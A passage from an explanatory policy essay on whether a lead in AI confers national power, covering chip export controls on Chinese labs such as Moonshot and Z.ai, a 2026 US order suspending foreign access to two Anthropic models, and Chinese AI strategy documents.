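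Moonshot reportedly expected to release models half as often without overseas computing, which suggests that such controls can work. Z.ai's difficulties also weaken the Brookings argument, which cited the company's GLM-5 as a capable model built entirely with Chinese chips. Nine months later, the new rule threatened to further delay the company's next flagship model. The Business Times reports that Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, based on an existing model a quarter of the planned size. Z.ai says a new design lets it match models about three to four times as large. If so, better methods can make up for some of the missing computing power.

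The rule may cost American chipmakers little. Data centres in Asia are already approaching American clients to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times, although the hourly rent for an Nvidia B300 chip has fallen 7 percent since the end of October. If American clients rent the chips instead, Nvidia's market share stays the same while the American compute advantage grows.

### Whether the lead belongs to a company or a country

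The argument usually treats a lead as belonging to a country, but private companies build and own the leading American models. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreigners' access to its two best models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

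Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the technique had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. A senior official blamed the restrictions on the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access returned on July 1.

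Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the order's breadth unprecedented. The Commerce Department often uses private letters to restrict sales to particular foreign companies, but this one covered every foreigner. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government now effectively licenses frontier models, although a June 2 executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

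The June order is evidence that officials accept the premise that AI capability can become power, at least in hacking. They put control of two models ahead of market share for almost three weeks. Such interruptions give foreign customers a reason to find another supplier. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on American models could help Chinese rivals sell theirs abroad.

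The order could also have reduced the lead, because a lab that relies on its best model for research would slow down if its foreign researchers couldn't use it. Switching off a company's models is also much easier than getting the company to use them as the government wants. The Defense Department had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February and had designated it a supply chain risk. A country could therefore have the leading developer and still struggle to turn that lead into military power.

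### What Chinese policy suggests

Chinese policy offers little sign that Beijing believes a lead in AI would be decisive. Transformer notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's most detailed national AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on spreading AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The country's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, much as Ding does.

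China's public plans could hide a secret project, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. But the Chinese government had made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state effort would probably require. A government that expected superintelligence within a year or two would also want every good chip it could get, but Beijing told Chinese companies to stop buying Nvidia's. It may have feared spying or wanted a better deal, but it apparently thought there was time to build up a Chinese chip industry.
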